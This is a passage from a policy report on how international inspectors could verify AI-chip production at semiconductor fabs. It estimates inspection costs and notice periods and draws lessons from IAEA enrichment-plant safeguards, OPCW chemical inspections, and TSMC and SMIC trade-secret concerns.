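| 13:00 | One-hour break, with inspectors still at the exits |
| 18:00 | Work in the cleanroom ends. The team compares its findings with the declaration and asks about anything that doesn't match |
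| 19:00 | The operator reviews the photographs, both sides sign a list of open questions, and shipments resume |

At three minutes per machine, one pair of inspectors could check all 25 scanners and 115 other machines in seven hours. If they checked a different 115 each month, they would cover the whole fab in nine months. The other pair could photograph wafers from 42 lots at ten minutes each. If 13 of the 2,400 lots on the line were false, they would have only about a 20% chance of finding one.

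Two hours' notice gives staff enough time to take 13 carriers out through a back door. Short notice therefore works best if inspectors already have cameras at the exits and can review the footage from those two hours. Inspectors would also need visas in advance, because otherwise their visa applications would be a warning.

### What the visit would cost

The half-hour stop in transport is probably the most expensive single item. MobileSyrup puts the price of a typical fab at $20–25 billion, and McGuire (2025) told Congress that manufacturing equipment makes up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced one. If the reference fab cost $20 billion and three-quarters of that went on tools that last five years, then an hour of idleness wastes

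$15 billion ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $340,000.

The sales value of the wafers gives a similar result. The fab finishes about 27 wafers an hour, worth $270,000 at $10,000 each. A 30-minute stop would cost at most about $170,000, and somewhat less in practice because many tools would still have wafers to work on. Stopping the line for the whole 11 hours would cost $3.8 million, plus the value of any wafers that missed the time limit for their next step.

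The inspectors would cost about as much as the half-hour stop. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. If a fab inspector earns the top figure, overheads double it, and each visit takes ten working days including travel and paperwork, ten inspectors cost about $120,000 a visit. Travel might add $50,000, bringing the cost to $170,000. With the stop included, the total is about $340,000 a visit, or $80 million a year for monthly visits to 20 fabs.

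That programme would need about 110 inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, has around 100. Finding inspectors might be harder than paying them, since chipmakers want the same engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect this hiring problem for AI inspections generally, and add that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years of service.

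A careless inspector could also destroy $250,000 of wafers by contaminating one lot, and an operator might blame inspectors for losses they hadn't caused. Letting the fab's own staff handle the wafers while inspectors watch would reduce both risks.

### How much notice to give

How much notice inspectors should give depends on what they want to find. An operator can move a carrier of wafers in minutes, but can't remove a 150-tonne scanner overnight, and would lose months of production if it took one out before every visit. Announced visits are therefore good enough for checking tools and rooms. Inspectors looking for undeclared lots have to arrive before staff can move them, or be on site all the time.

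| | Announced, once a year | Short notice, once a month | Resident team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors for 20 fabs | About 9 | About 110 | 200 |
| Best use | Tools, rooms and floor plan | The same, plus lots on the line that day | Lots and tool changes throughout the year |
| Main weakness | The operator can clear the line of hidden lots | The operator can work between visits | Inspectors see far more of the fab's secrets |

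Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so a resident team of ten could always have two inspectors on duty. They could easily check the five or six lots a day that the sampling plan requires. Under the same pay assumptions, the team would cost $2.6 million a year, less than the roughly $4 million for monthly visits, because it would not need to travel or stop the transport system.

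Companies and states would find resident inspectors harder to accept. They would work inside the fab, whereas the American inspectors at Votkinsk had to stay outside the missile plant. Scher and colleagues point to a closer precedent in American meat plants, which can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. A similar rule would bar a fab's operator from starting AI wafers while it kept the inspectors out. Inspectors who spent years at one fab might also grow too friendly with its staff, so the inspecting body should rotate them.

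An agreement would probably also allow special visits when somebody suspects cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states have tended not to demand such visits when the suspect had a powerful ally. They suggest that anomalies in monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically. At a fab, the trigger could be an unexplained discrepancy in the wafer balance or a broken counter.

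### The outsiders who already go in

Equipment makers probably see more of other companies' fabs than anyone else. EUV scanners need constant maintenance by ASML's engineers, according to TechSpot. The United States has never allowed the sale of an EUV scanner to China, but TechSpot reported in June 2026 that the US Commerce Secretary had asked ASML's leaders whether one might have reached the country. ASML does maintain older scanners in Chinese fabs. According to a book described by 3DTested, ASML's chief executive once proposed that engineers there report to Washington on what they saw.

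In 2024 the Biden administration urged the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines in China, according to Fortune (2024). That would have made the machines harder to keep running, but it would also have removed some of the few foreigners who saw them at work. Chinese fabs would have reason to exclude engineers they thought were spying, so an agreement would do better to require suppliers to report a few specific facts openly, such as each tool's serial number, location and upgrades.

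Customers send auditors too. Carmakers, for example, want to know that a fab follows the agreed process and investigates defects. These auditors usually come by appointment and look at records for the customer's own chips, so they would have little chance of noticing chips made for someone else.

The US military has a stricter system for its own suppliers. Since 2004, the Defense Microelectronics Activity has accredited "trusted foundries" to make sensitive chips. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper from the defence industry association NDIA, explains that full accreditation essentially requires clearance for secret work, which rules out most foreign fabs. The requirements had also put off American fabs. In 2017 the most advanced accredited process was at 32 nanometres, although commercial fabs had reached 14. The programme protects the customer's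 designs at a fab that wants the business. Its history suggests that leading fabs may decline if the terms are too demanding, so a treaty would have to make inspection compulsory.

US end-use checks in China come closer to inspecting an unwilling site. Officials visit a buyer to confirm that it still has an exported item and uses it as promised. A company that prevents the visit may end up on a US trade blacklist, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. But officials check the imported machine, not what the fab makes with it, and they need permission from the Chinese authorities.

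These checks are also rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks after shipment in China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, across all industries, or about one for every 14,600 exports. The number rose from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024. Of the 642, 99 were still open in the bureau's records. Officials had never carried out 23 of those, and another 38 had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because their software couldn't send reminders. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. An international inspectorate could fail in the same way, so it should publish how many visits it has planned, finished and left unresolved.

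Some fabs in China accepted the possibility of American visits in return for easier imports. Under the validated end-user programme, an approved company could receive specified US equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. Officials considered whether a company agreed to on-site reviews when deciding whether to approve it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the Chinese operations of Samsung and SK hynix, and a former Intel plant in Dalian, from the programme, effective at the end of 2025. The bureau expected this to add about 1,000 licence applications a year.

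TSMC's fab in Nanjing lost the same status, and Tom's Hardware reports that it then received an annual licence for American equipment. Samsung and SK hynix also got licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025) traces the new system to a "site license" that the Commerce Department proposed to South Korean officials. Washington now decides each year whether to renew the licences, which gives it more leverage over the fabs.

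SMIC was once in the programme too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2013) added one of its facilities to the list of approved sites. In 2020, according to Kharon, the bureau put SMIC on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. A company that has lost its import privileges has little reason to keep admitting American officials, so an agreement should not make inspectors' access depend on privileges that either side can withdraw.

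## What safeguards at uranium enrichment plants show

Uranium enrichment plants resemble declared fabs more closely than any other sites that international inspectors visit. An enrichment plant is a commercial factory in a known location. Its owner closely guards the design of its machines, and the same machines could make a forbidden product as well as the permitted one. The IAEA has a treaty right to enter these plants, so its access does not depend on trade privileges.

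Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with up to about 5% U-235, and a bomb typically needs around 90%. To raise the share, an enrichment plant spins uranium in centrifuges as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so operators connect many of them into a cascade. The enriched product and the depleted leftovers, called tails, flow through separate pipes into steel cylinders.

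Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium if the operator feeds the product of one cascade into another. Making enough for one bomb from uranium already enriched to 5%, as in reactor fuel, takes only about a quarter of the enrichment work needed from natural uranium, according to an idealised calculation in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016).

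### What the IAEA has to detect

Goldston and colleagues list three kinds of misuse that the IAEA must be able to detect at an enrichment plant, and each has a rough equivalent in a fab.

| Misuse of an enrichment plant | Nearest equivalent in a fab |
|---|---|
| Removing declared uranium | Keeping working dies that the operator reported as rejects |
| Making undeclared product from undeclared uranium | Starting unreported wafers |
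| Enriching uranium above the declared maximum | Printing AI chips in lots declared as phone chips |

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to build one bomb. Under the resulting goals, given in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), inspectors should detect the production and diversion of 25 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more within a month, and of 75 kg of U-235 in natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium within a year.

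These numbers are dated. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook on safeguards (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), explains that the one-year goal dates from a time when most plants used gaseous diffusion, an older process that operators could not quickly convert to making bomb material. If the IAEA set the goal today, with centrifuges in mind, it would choose a much shorter period. Critics have also argued that a technically advanced state could build a bomb with 2.5 to 5 kg of highly enriched uranium.

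A detection goal for chips would probably become outdated sooner than one for uranium, because each generation of AI chips has more computing power per die. It would also be harder to justify, since no amount of computing power is equivalent to the uranium needed for one bomb. An agreement could express the goal in computing power instead of dies and set dates for reviewing it.

### Material unaccounted for

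To find out whether uranium is missing, the IAEA uses a sum much like the wafer balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Inspectors compare the operator's records with randomly chosen cylinders. They read the identification numbers, weigh the cylinders and measure the radiation coming through the steel. Durst and colleagues say that inspectors visit either every month by appointment or three to six times a year at short notice. They also check the whole inventory at least once a year, which can take ten inspectors five working days.

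A busy plant would ship many cylinders between inspectors' visits, and Rosenthal and colleagues note that the IAEA could not afford to station an inspector there full-time. The IAEA therefore developed the mailbox declaration. For each cylinder, the operator records the weight, enrichment, identification number and production date in a form it can't later change. The operator then keeps the cylinder for an agreed period, and inspectors arrive at random times to check the cylinders still there.

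The uranium balance is never exact, because some material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. Inspectors also depend partly on the operator's equipment. The operator's scales are normally accurate to about 0.01% of a cylinder's weight, whereas the inspectors' portable scales are accurate to only 1–5%, according to Durst and colleagues.

Even small errors matter at a large plant. The one that Goldston and colleagues use as an example could fuel about 30 large reactors and makes about 45 tonnes of 5% uranium a month, which contains

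45,000 kg × 0.05 = 2,250 kg of U-235.

Suppose the measurements have a standard error of 0.2%, or 4.5 kg a month. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the error over a year would be 4.5 × √12, or about 16 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument pushes every reading in the same direction, so the errors would add up to 4.5 × 12 = 54 kg. The table is based on this worst case and leaves out errors in measuring the natural uranium and the tails.

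| | Plant one-eighth the size | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| U-235 in a year's product | 3,375 kg | 27,000 kg |
| Standard error at 0.2% | 7 kg | 54 kg |
| Alarm at three standard errors | 20 kg | 162 kg |
| Chance of detecting a loss of 75 kg | Nearly 100% | About 5% |

Lowering the large plant's alarm threshold to 75 kg would raise the chance of detecting such a loss to 50%, but it would also cause a false alarm about once every 12 years at a plant where no material was being diverted. In practice, the IAEA may ask for extra checks when the unexplained amount approaches 75 kg. If the amount stays at or above that level, the IAEA may declare an anomaly and report it to its board.

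### How inspectors got into the cascade halls

Even a perfect balance of declared uranium would not prove that a plant had never made highly enriched uranium, because the operator could have used undeclared uranium. Inspectors therefore wanted to see inside the cascade halls. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the US national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused to let inspectors into its cascade hall. They could work outside it, but they could not give assurance from there that nobody was enriching uranium further.

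The governments that owned centrifuge technology feared that inspectors would learn how the machines worked, because a commercial rival could profit from the design and another state could use it to make bombs. Operators also worried about the burden of inspections. The inspectorates risked vouching for a plant without ever having entered its most important room. Governments also disagreed about whether inspectors should look for undeclared activities at all. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that such disputes delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

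The project that settled the matter began in November 1980 and included Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. Even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which shared an enrichment company, Urenco, struggled to agree. By late 1981, according to Walker, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo.

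*Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that the group settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" after two and a half years. Inspectors can enter a cascade hall about two hours after they notify the state, typically 4 to 14 times a year. By comparison, the standard safeguards agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides.

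Inside the hall, inspectors look for pipes that connect cascades in series and for undeclared equipment that adds or removes uranium. They compare what they see with an album of reference photographs, which stays at the plant under the joint seal of the IAEA and the national authorities. They can measure radiation from the pipes and wipe surfaces to check for uranium particles. But Durst and colleagues say operators seldom let inspectors take gas samples from the hall and generally don't allow cameras there. Some countries also refuse visits at night, at weekends or on holidays.

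Inspectors do not need to see a centrifuge's most secret parts, the rotors and bearings inside its closed casing, because the evidence of misuse is mostly in the pipes outside. This made a compromise on access possible. A fab's secrets are harder to separate from the evidence, since an inspector looking for AI dies has to look at the product itself.

All six governments committed to the arrangement, including Britain and the United States, which already had nuclear weapons. No company in these countries could therefore gain an advantage by escaping inspections that its competitors had to accept. A chip agreement would need similar equality among the main chipmaking countries, but it would have to include rivals, whereas the six governments were on friendly terms.

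### One rebuilt unit and a false maintenance report

Visits every few weeks may be too infrequent for a very large plant. Goldston and colleagues use an example plant with eight units, each with ten cascades of about 1,000 centrifuges. In one of their scenarios, the operator changes the pipes in a single unit so that nine cascades enrich 5% uranium to about 34% and the tenth enriches that to 94%. The other seven units keep making 5% uranium to supply it.

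With ten days' production already in stock, the plant could make 17 significant quantities a month, enough material for 17 bombs. Changing the pipes might take only days, so inspectors could meet the IAEA's one-month goal and still arrive after the operator had made that much. The calculation is rough because it assumes round numbers for the centrifuges and leaves out the time needed for rebuilding.

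Goldston and colleagues describe instruments that could detect this between visits.

| Instrument | What it measures | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment monitor on a unit's main pipes | The share of U-235 in the gas | Does not show how much gas is flowing |
| Load cells at the filling and emptying stations | The changing weight of each cylinder | Inspectors share the equipment with the operator |
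| Automatic cylinder station | Uranium and U-235 in each cylinder entering or leaving | Still in development in 2016 |
| Proposed flow meter under IAEA seal | How fast gas moves through the pipes | Needed further development |

Together, the instruments would show that normal flow through at least one unit had stopped. The load cells are the weak point because the IAEA does not fully control them. The flow meter would give inspectors a measurement that the operator could not alter.

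But the operator could falsely tell the IAEA that it had shut the unit for maintenance. Inspectors would then expect the instruments to show no flow, just as they would expect a counter on a broken scanner to show no wafers. To catch this, Goldston and colleagues suggest sealing the points where an operator could connect new pipes and installing lasers that detect the gas released when someone cuts into an existing pipe. Software could compare camera images of the pipes and report any change without sending the images out of the plant.

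To protect secrets, each instrument at an enrichment plant might send only two bits of data every six hours, showing whether it was working and whether a person needed to check the unit. The counters and mask readers on a fab's scanners could report in the same way, as long as inspectors could examine the stored data after an alarm. At enrichment plants, the system might also save operators time by letting them ship cylinders without waiting for an inspector. Chipmakers might accept monitoring more readily if it let them ship wafers faster.

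### Fordow and the loss of access in Iran

Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no one had detected or reported any meaningful diversion of declared uranium or misuse of a declared plant under safeguards. This could mean that inspections deter cheating, or that inspectors missed some.

A later case in Iran shows more clearly what an unannounced visit can find. On 21 January 2023, IAEA inspectors went to Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, where Iran was openly enriching uranium to 60%. They found that Iran had changed the connection between two cascades without telling them. Dawn's *IAEA accuses Tehran of ‘changing enrichment setup’* (2023) reports that the IAEA called the new arrangement "substantially different" from the declared one and inspected the plant more often afterwards. Iran kept enriching uranium to 60% even after the inspectors found the change.

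In June 2025, Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. By February 2026, inspectors had returned to nearly all the undamaged sites but to none of the four declared enrichment plants, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The IAEA estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. The agency could no longer say where that uranium was.

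Satellite images showed vehicles near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the IAEA could not confirm what was happening at the damaged sites without going in. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began that day. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

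*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. In November, the IAEA told its board that in the previous quarter it had inspected only the Bushehr power plant in Iran, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States complained that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, meaning that inspectors no longer had an unbroken record connecting the stock with their last measurements.

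A similar gap at a fab could leave millions of dies uncounted by inspectors. If a state shut inspectors out of the reference fab for 17 months and used every new wafer for AI chips, the first would be ready after three months, and the fab could finish more than 8 million working dies over the remaining 14. When inspectors returned, they could count the wafers on the line again, but they would have no count of their own for the dies that had left.

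A treaty cannot force a state to admit inspectors, but it can specify what happens if the state refuses. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the IAEA can report to its board that it is unable to verify that no uranium is missing, even if it cannot prove that any is. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the board reported it to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. A chip agreement should also treat a refusal as a violation, so that other states can respond before anyone finds a hidden chip.

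### Where a fab is easier or harder to inspect

The measurement error at an enrichment plant grows with its output, but the unexplained difference at a fab need not grow with the fab's size, because inspectors can count wafers one by one. This advantage disappears if the operator lies about what is on the wafers. Nuclear inspectors can account for U-235 as well as total uranium, and a radiation reading would expose weapons-grade uranium in a cylinder labelled as reactor fuel. Inspectors at a fab have no such reading for AI chips, so they have to look at the circuits.

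Enrichment also leaves traces. When uranium hexafluoride leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms particles that settle on nearby surfaces. Inspectors wipe those surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can look for particles more enriched than the plant has declared. These particles may remain after the operator has removed the uranium and restored the pipes. No similar trace is known for AI chips, because a fab makes AI chips and phone chips from the same silicon, films and gases. Once the chips from a hidden run have left the building, inspectors would have to look for leftover masks, rejected wafers or records that don't match.

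An enrichment plant makes essentially one product, and inspectors can tell whether it is allowed from a single number, the percentage of U-235, which a monitor can measure through the wall of a pipe. A foundry may make hundreds of products for many customers, and inspectors would need to know which designs count as AI chips before they could check any of them. Because new designs would arrive all the time, inspectors could not rely on a fixed album of photographs as they do in a cascade hall. They could still use an album for the fab's machines and rooms, which change more slowly.

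The operator of a large enrichment plant would probably have to change its pipes to make weapons-grade uranium quickly, and inspectors walking through the cascade hall could see the new connections. A fab's operator only has to load a different mask and recipe to make undeclared chips. On the one-day visit to the reference fab, inspectors had about a 20% chance of finding one of 13 false lots. If the lots stayed on the line through three monthly visits, the chance would rise to only about 50%. Fabs therefore need more frequent sampling or more continuous monitoring than cascade halls have had.

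However, fabs work more slowly than enrichment plants. The example enrichment plant might be able to make its first bomb's worth of material within days of changing its pipes, while an ordinary wafer spends three months on the line. Even the fastest lots at the reference fab would take about 19 days. If inspectors found an AI chip's mask loaded for a lot of phone chips at one of the first layers, they would usually have weeks to find the wafers before anyone could use the chips.

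## Trade secrets, managed access and the chemical weapons precedent

To find those wafers in time, inspectors would have to open carriers and look at circuits that belong to the fab's customers. The Hexapartite compromise kept the centrifuges closed, but nearly every useful check in a fab would expose something that the operator or a customer wants to keep secret.

### What a foundry could lose

| Information | Checks that would expose it | Value to a commercial rival | Value to a hostile state |
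|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Tool logs; a glance at a tool's screen | Saves months of experiments | Helps its own fabs catch up |
| Yield | Wafer maps; counts of good and rejected dies | Shows the fab's costs and how far it could cut prices | Shows how well export controls are working |
| Capacity and tools | Floor plans; tool lists; wafer counters | Shows how many more orders the fab could take | Shows which suppliers to cut off |
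| Customers and orders | Lot lists; shipping records | Shows whom to approach, and when they will launch products | Identifies suppliers to the military |
| Unreleased designs | Layout files; masks; photographs of wafers | Lets a customer's competitor copy or prepare | May reveal security flaws to exploit |

The value of a yield figure to a competitor is fairly easy to estimate. If the reference fab charges $10,000 for an AI wafer, its customer gets 31.4 good dies at about $318 each. A rival foundry with a yield of 60% would get 38.4 good dies from the same wafer. If it knew the reference fab's yield, it could charge up to about $12,200 per wafer and still match the reference fab's price per good die. Without that figure, it might charge too little, or charge too much and lose the order.

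A foundry has good reason to resist inspection. It makes chips for competing companies, and each hands over years of design work because it trusts the foundry to keep that work from the others. A leak can't be undone, and the foundry would bear the loss even if an inspector caused it, perhaps without finding out for years. Regular visits would reveal more than a single one, since twelve monthly yield figures show how fast a fab solves its problems. Any agreement worth having would probably include both the United States and China, so TSMC might have to show its lot lists to inspectors whose government wants its technology.

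### How TSMC answered Washington in 2021

TSMC faced a milder request during the chip shortage of 2021, when the US Commerce Department asked chip companies around the world to fill in a questionnaire by 8 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply* (2021) covered annual sales by type of chip and process generation, spare capacity, production times, and stocks of finished and half-finished chips. For the products with the largest backlogs, it also covered where each was made and packaged, its top three customers, and each customer's share of sales. An AI chip agreement would need most of this information, as well as yields and some access to designs, which the questionnaire left out.

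When the US government asked TSMC for supply chain information, the company's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said it would not leak sensitive information, especially about customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt*. TSMC told Caixin that "we will never provide our confidential client information" (*Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information*, 2021). Kung Ming-hsin, a Taiwanese minister who sat on TSMC's board, told legislators that confidentiality agreements bound the company, the Taipei Times reported. The request was voluntary, but US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had other tools if companies did not cooperate.

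TSMC eventually filed three documents, two of them restricted. Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) reports that the public document gave revenue and each chip type's share of production, but left out customers' names, inventories and bottlenecks. The restricted documents contained TSMC's own confidential business information. Outsiders don't know what that information was, but the company said it had disclosed nothing specific to any customer.

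TSMC refused to discuss its customers but was willing to tell a government some of its own secrets privately. It was also free to refuse. Since 2025, however, the US foundry rule has required foundries to report product names and quantities for some designers, and confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law demands. TSMC would therefore probably admit inspectors if Taiwanese law required it, and would probably fight hardest over yields and recipes. Both predictions are inferences. TSMC does not seem to have commented publicly on inspections under an AI agreement.

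### The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets

A criminal case that began in 2025 shows how valuable some of these secrets are to an outsider. Chen Li-ming worked in a yield engineering unit at TSMC before joining the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells TSMC chipmaking tools. He asked former colleagues for information on the etching equipment used for 2-nanometre chips. Tokyo Electron could use this information to evaluate and improve its own machines. Prosecutors said Chen wanted to help the company win more orders for TSMC's most advanced processes, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

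香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency's report, says that the colleagues opened internal files on their work laptops and he photographed the screens with his phone. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, wasn't authorized to use the database, so he borrowed the password of a colleague who didn't know what Chen was doing. This went on from August 2023 until TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities in July 2025.

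In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and two other engineers to three and two years. A Tokyo Electron employee who had destroyed evidence received a suspended sentence. The court fined the company's Taiwanese arm NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but may suspend the fine if the company pays TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million. The Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

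The damage may have been limited. TSMC said that Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese arm was not a competitor and that the secrets had gone no further (ARY News, *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*). A newer case is closer to what foundries would fear from an agreement that includes rival states. In July 2026, prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing technology to transfer to China (Chen 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). A former deputy manager allegedly copied 21 confidential documents (James 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

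Both cases partly support the foundries' argument. If TSMC took nearly two years to notice people photographing its screens, an international inspectorate could easily miss an inspector who did the same. An inspectorate would also want to hire people like Chen Li-ming, who understand yield and etching and can expect good offers from toolmakers afterwards. But the cases also weaken the argument, because everyone accused was an insider or worked for a supplier. A fab already trusts thousands of employees with its secrets, and it also lets in toolmakers' engineers and customers' auditors. Ten escorted inspectors without passwords would probably add little to the risk of a leak.

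### Why SMIC has more to fear

The danger for SMIC comes less from competitors than from the US government, which has put it on a trade blacklist. SMIC does not seem to have commented publicly on inspections either, so its objections have to be inferred from its situation.

To estimate SMIC's capacity, inspectors would need a list of its tools, with serial numbers and upgrades. American officials could use the same list to learn which foreign machines still worked, which had parts from the secondary market, where Chinese tools had replaced foreign ones, and which steps depended on a supplier they could still cut off. Interviews with technicians could reveal which outside engineers help SMIC. If this information leaked, SMIC could lose the ability to repair its scanners, a different risk from the lost orders that TSMC could face if its secrets leaked.

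Members of an agreement could promise not to use inspection findings to impose sanctions, and could accept every tool in the first declaration, whatever its origin. SMIC might not believe the promise, because officials who had seen the list of tools could act on it and claim the information came from elsewhere. Keeping the list from governments would be safer. ASML could give the inspectorate the serial numbers of the scanners it had sold, and the inspectorate could compare them with the serial numbers on the scanners in the fab. Member governments would learn only how many did not match. SMIC would still have to trust the inspectorate's staff and computers.

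### How chemical inspectors protect secrets

Chemical companies had similar worries about trade secrets in the early 1990s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets the OPCW inspect ordinary chemical plants to check that they are not making any. In a 1993 paper, OTA, then the US Congress's technology research office, described an unavoidable tradeoff between checking compliance and protecting trade secrets. It concluded that companies could reduce the risk to their secrets by preparing for inspections.

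The Chemical Weapons Convention divides plants by the chemicals they handle. It lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, and also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals and might be able to make weapons. OPCW (2025) gives the number of inspections in 2024 and the inspector-days they took.

| Class of plant | What it handles | Inspections in 2024 | Average inspector-days |
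|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | Weapons ingredients with some legitimate uses, not made in large commercial quantities | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | Weapons ingredients that industry makes in large quantities | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 137 | 8 |

The last class is the closest to a fab that makes only phone chips. A plant in this class declares nothing forbidden, and inspectors visit because it could make something else. Visits are rare. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 66 British organisations declared this kind of production and the OPCW inspected three sites. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 22 years. A fab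 that can switch to AI chips by loading other masks would need far more attention.

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, which took 2,223 inspector-days. Its target before the pandemic was 241 inspections a year. Sending ten inspectors to each of 20 fabs for one day a month would take 2,400 inspector-days a year, about as much on-site work as the OPCW's whole industry programme.

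The OPCW and the state usually negotiate a facility agreement before routine inspections begin at the more sensitive plants. The agreement sets out which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they take and analyse samples, and what instruments they may use, according to the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. A similar agreement for a fab could settle in advance whether inspectors may photograph a wafer, at what resolution, and who keeps the picture.

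During the visit, the state may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. It can then use managed access to protect them. Under the Convention's rules for inspections of suspected violations, staff may cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers and let inspectors enter only a few rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. If a state keeps inspectors away from something, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way.

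The annex also restricts what inspectors do with information. They may request only what they need and may not record things they learn by accident. They may leave plans and photographs locked up at the plant. Their reports contain only facts that bear on compliance. The OPCW has even withheld the name of one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons, calling it "a State Party" in its reports.

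OPCW inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but their duty not to disclose what they learned has no end date. The organisation can punish staff who break the rules and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the annex says the organisation itself is not liable for a leak, which foundries would find hard to accept. American law is stricter about the data that chipmakers submit when applying for US subsidies. A federal employee who reveals trade secrets without authority can go to prison, according to NIST's *Handling of Confidential Information*. A chip agreement could require every member to pass such a law for inspectors and set up an insurance fund to compensate a fab for a proven leak.

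The OPCW's chemical analysis is a useful model for inspecting fabs. Inspectors use an instrument that separates a sample into its ingredients and breaks each one into fragments, whose masses identify the chemical. Software compares these masses with a library of known chemicals. In its restricted mode, the software displays only matches with listed chemicals, so inspectors can learn that a tank contains no nerve agent ingredient without learning what the company makes in it.

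A camera in a fab could work similarly, but it could not rely on a list of forbidden chips, because a cheater might make one that is not on the list. Its software would have to compare the wafer with the operator's declared design and report any mismatch.

### The record of chemical inspections

The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). China had hosted its 500th by the end of 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Chinese factories have therefore already received international inspectors, although few chemical plants are as sensitive as SMIC's fabs. The British government reports that all five UK inspections in 2025 ended without unresolved issues.

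There seems to be no published case of a company losing a trade secret to an OPCW inspector. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a company might not discover a leak or might keep it quiet. Spies also target the inspectorate. In 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers caught trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a parked car. An inspectorate with data on every advanced fab would attract more attempts, which is a good reason to leave most records at the fabs.

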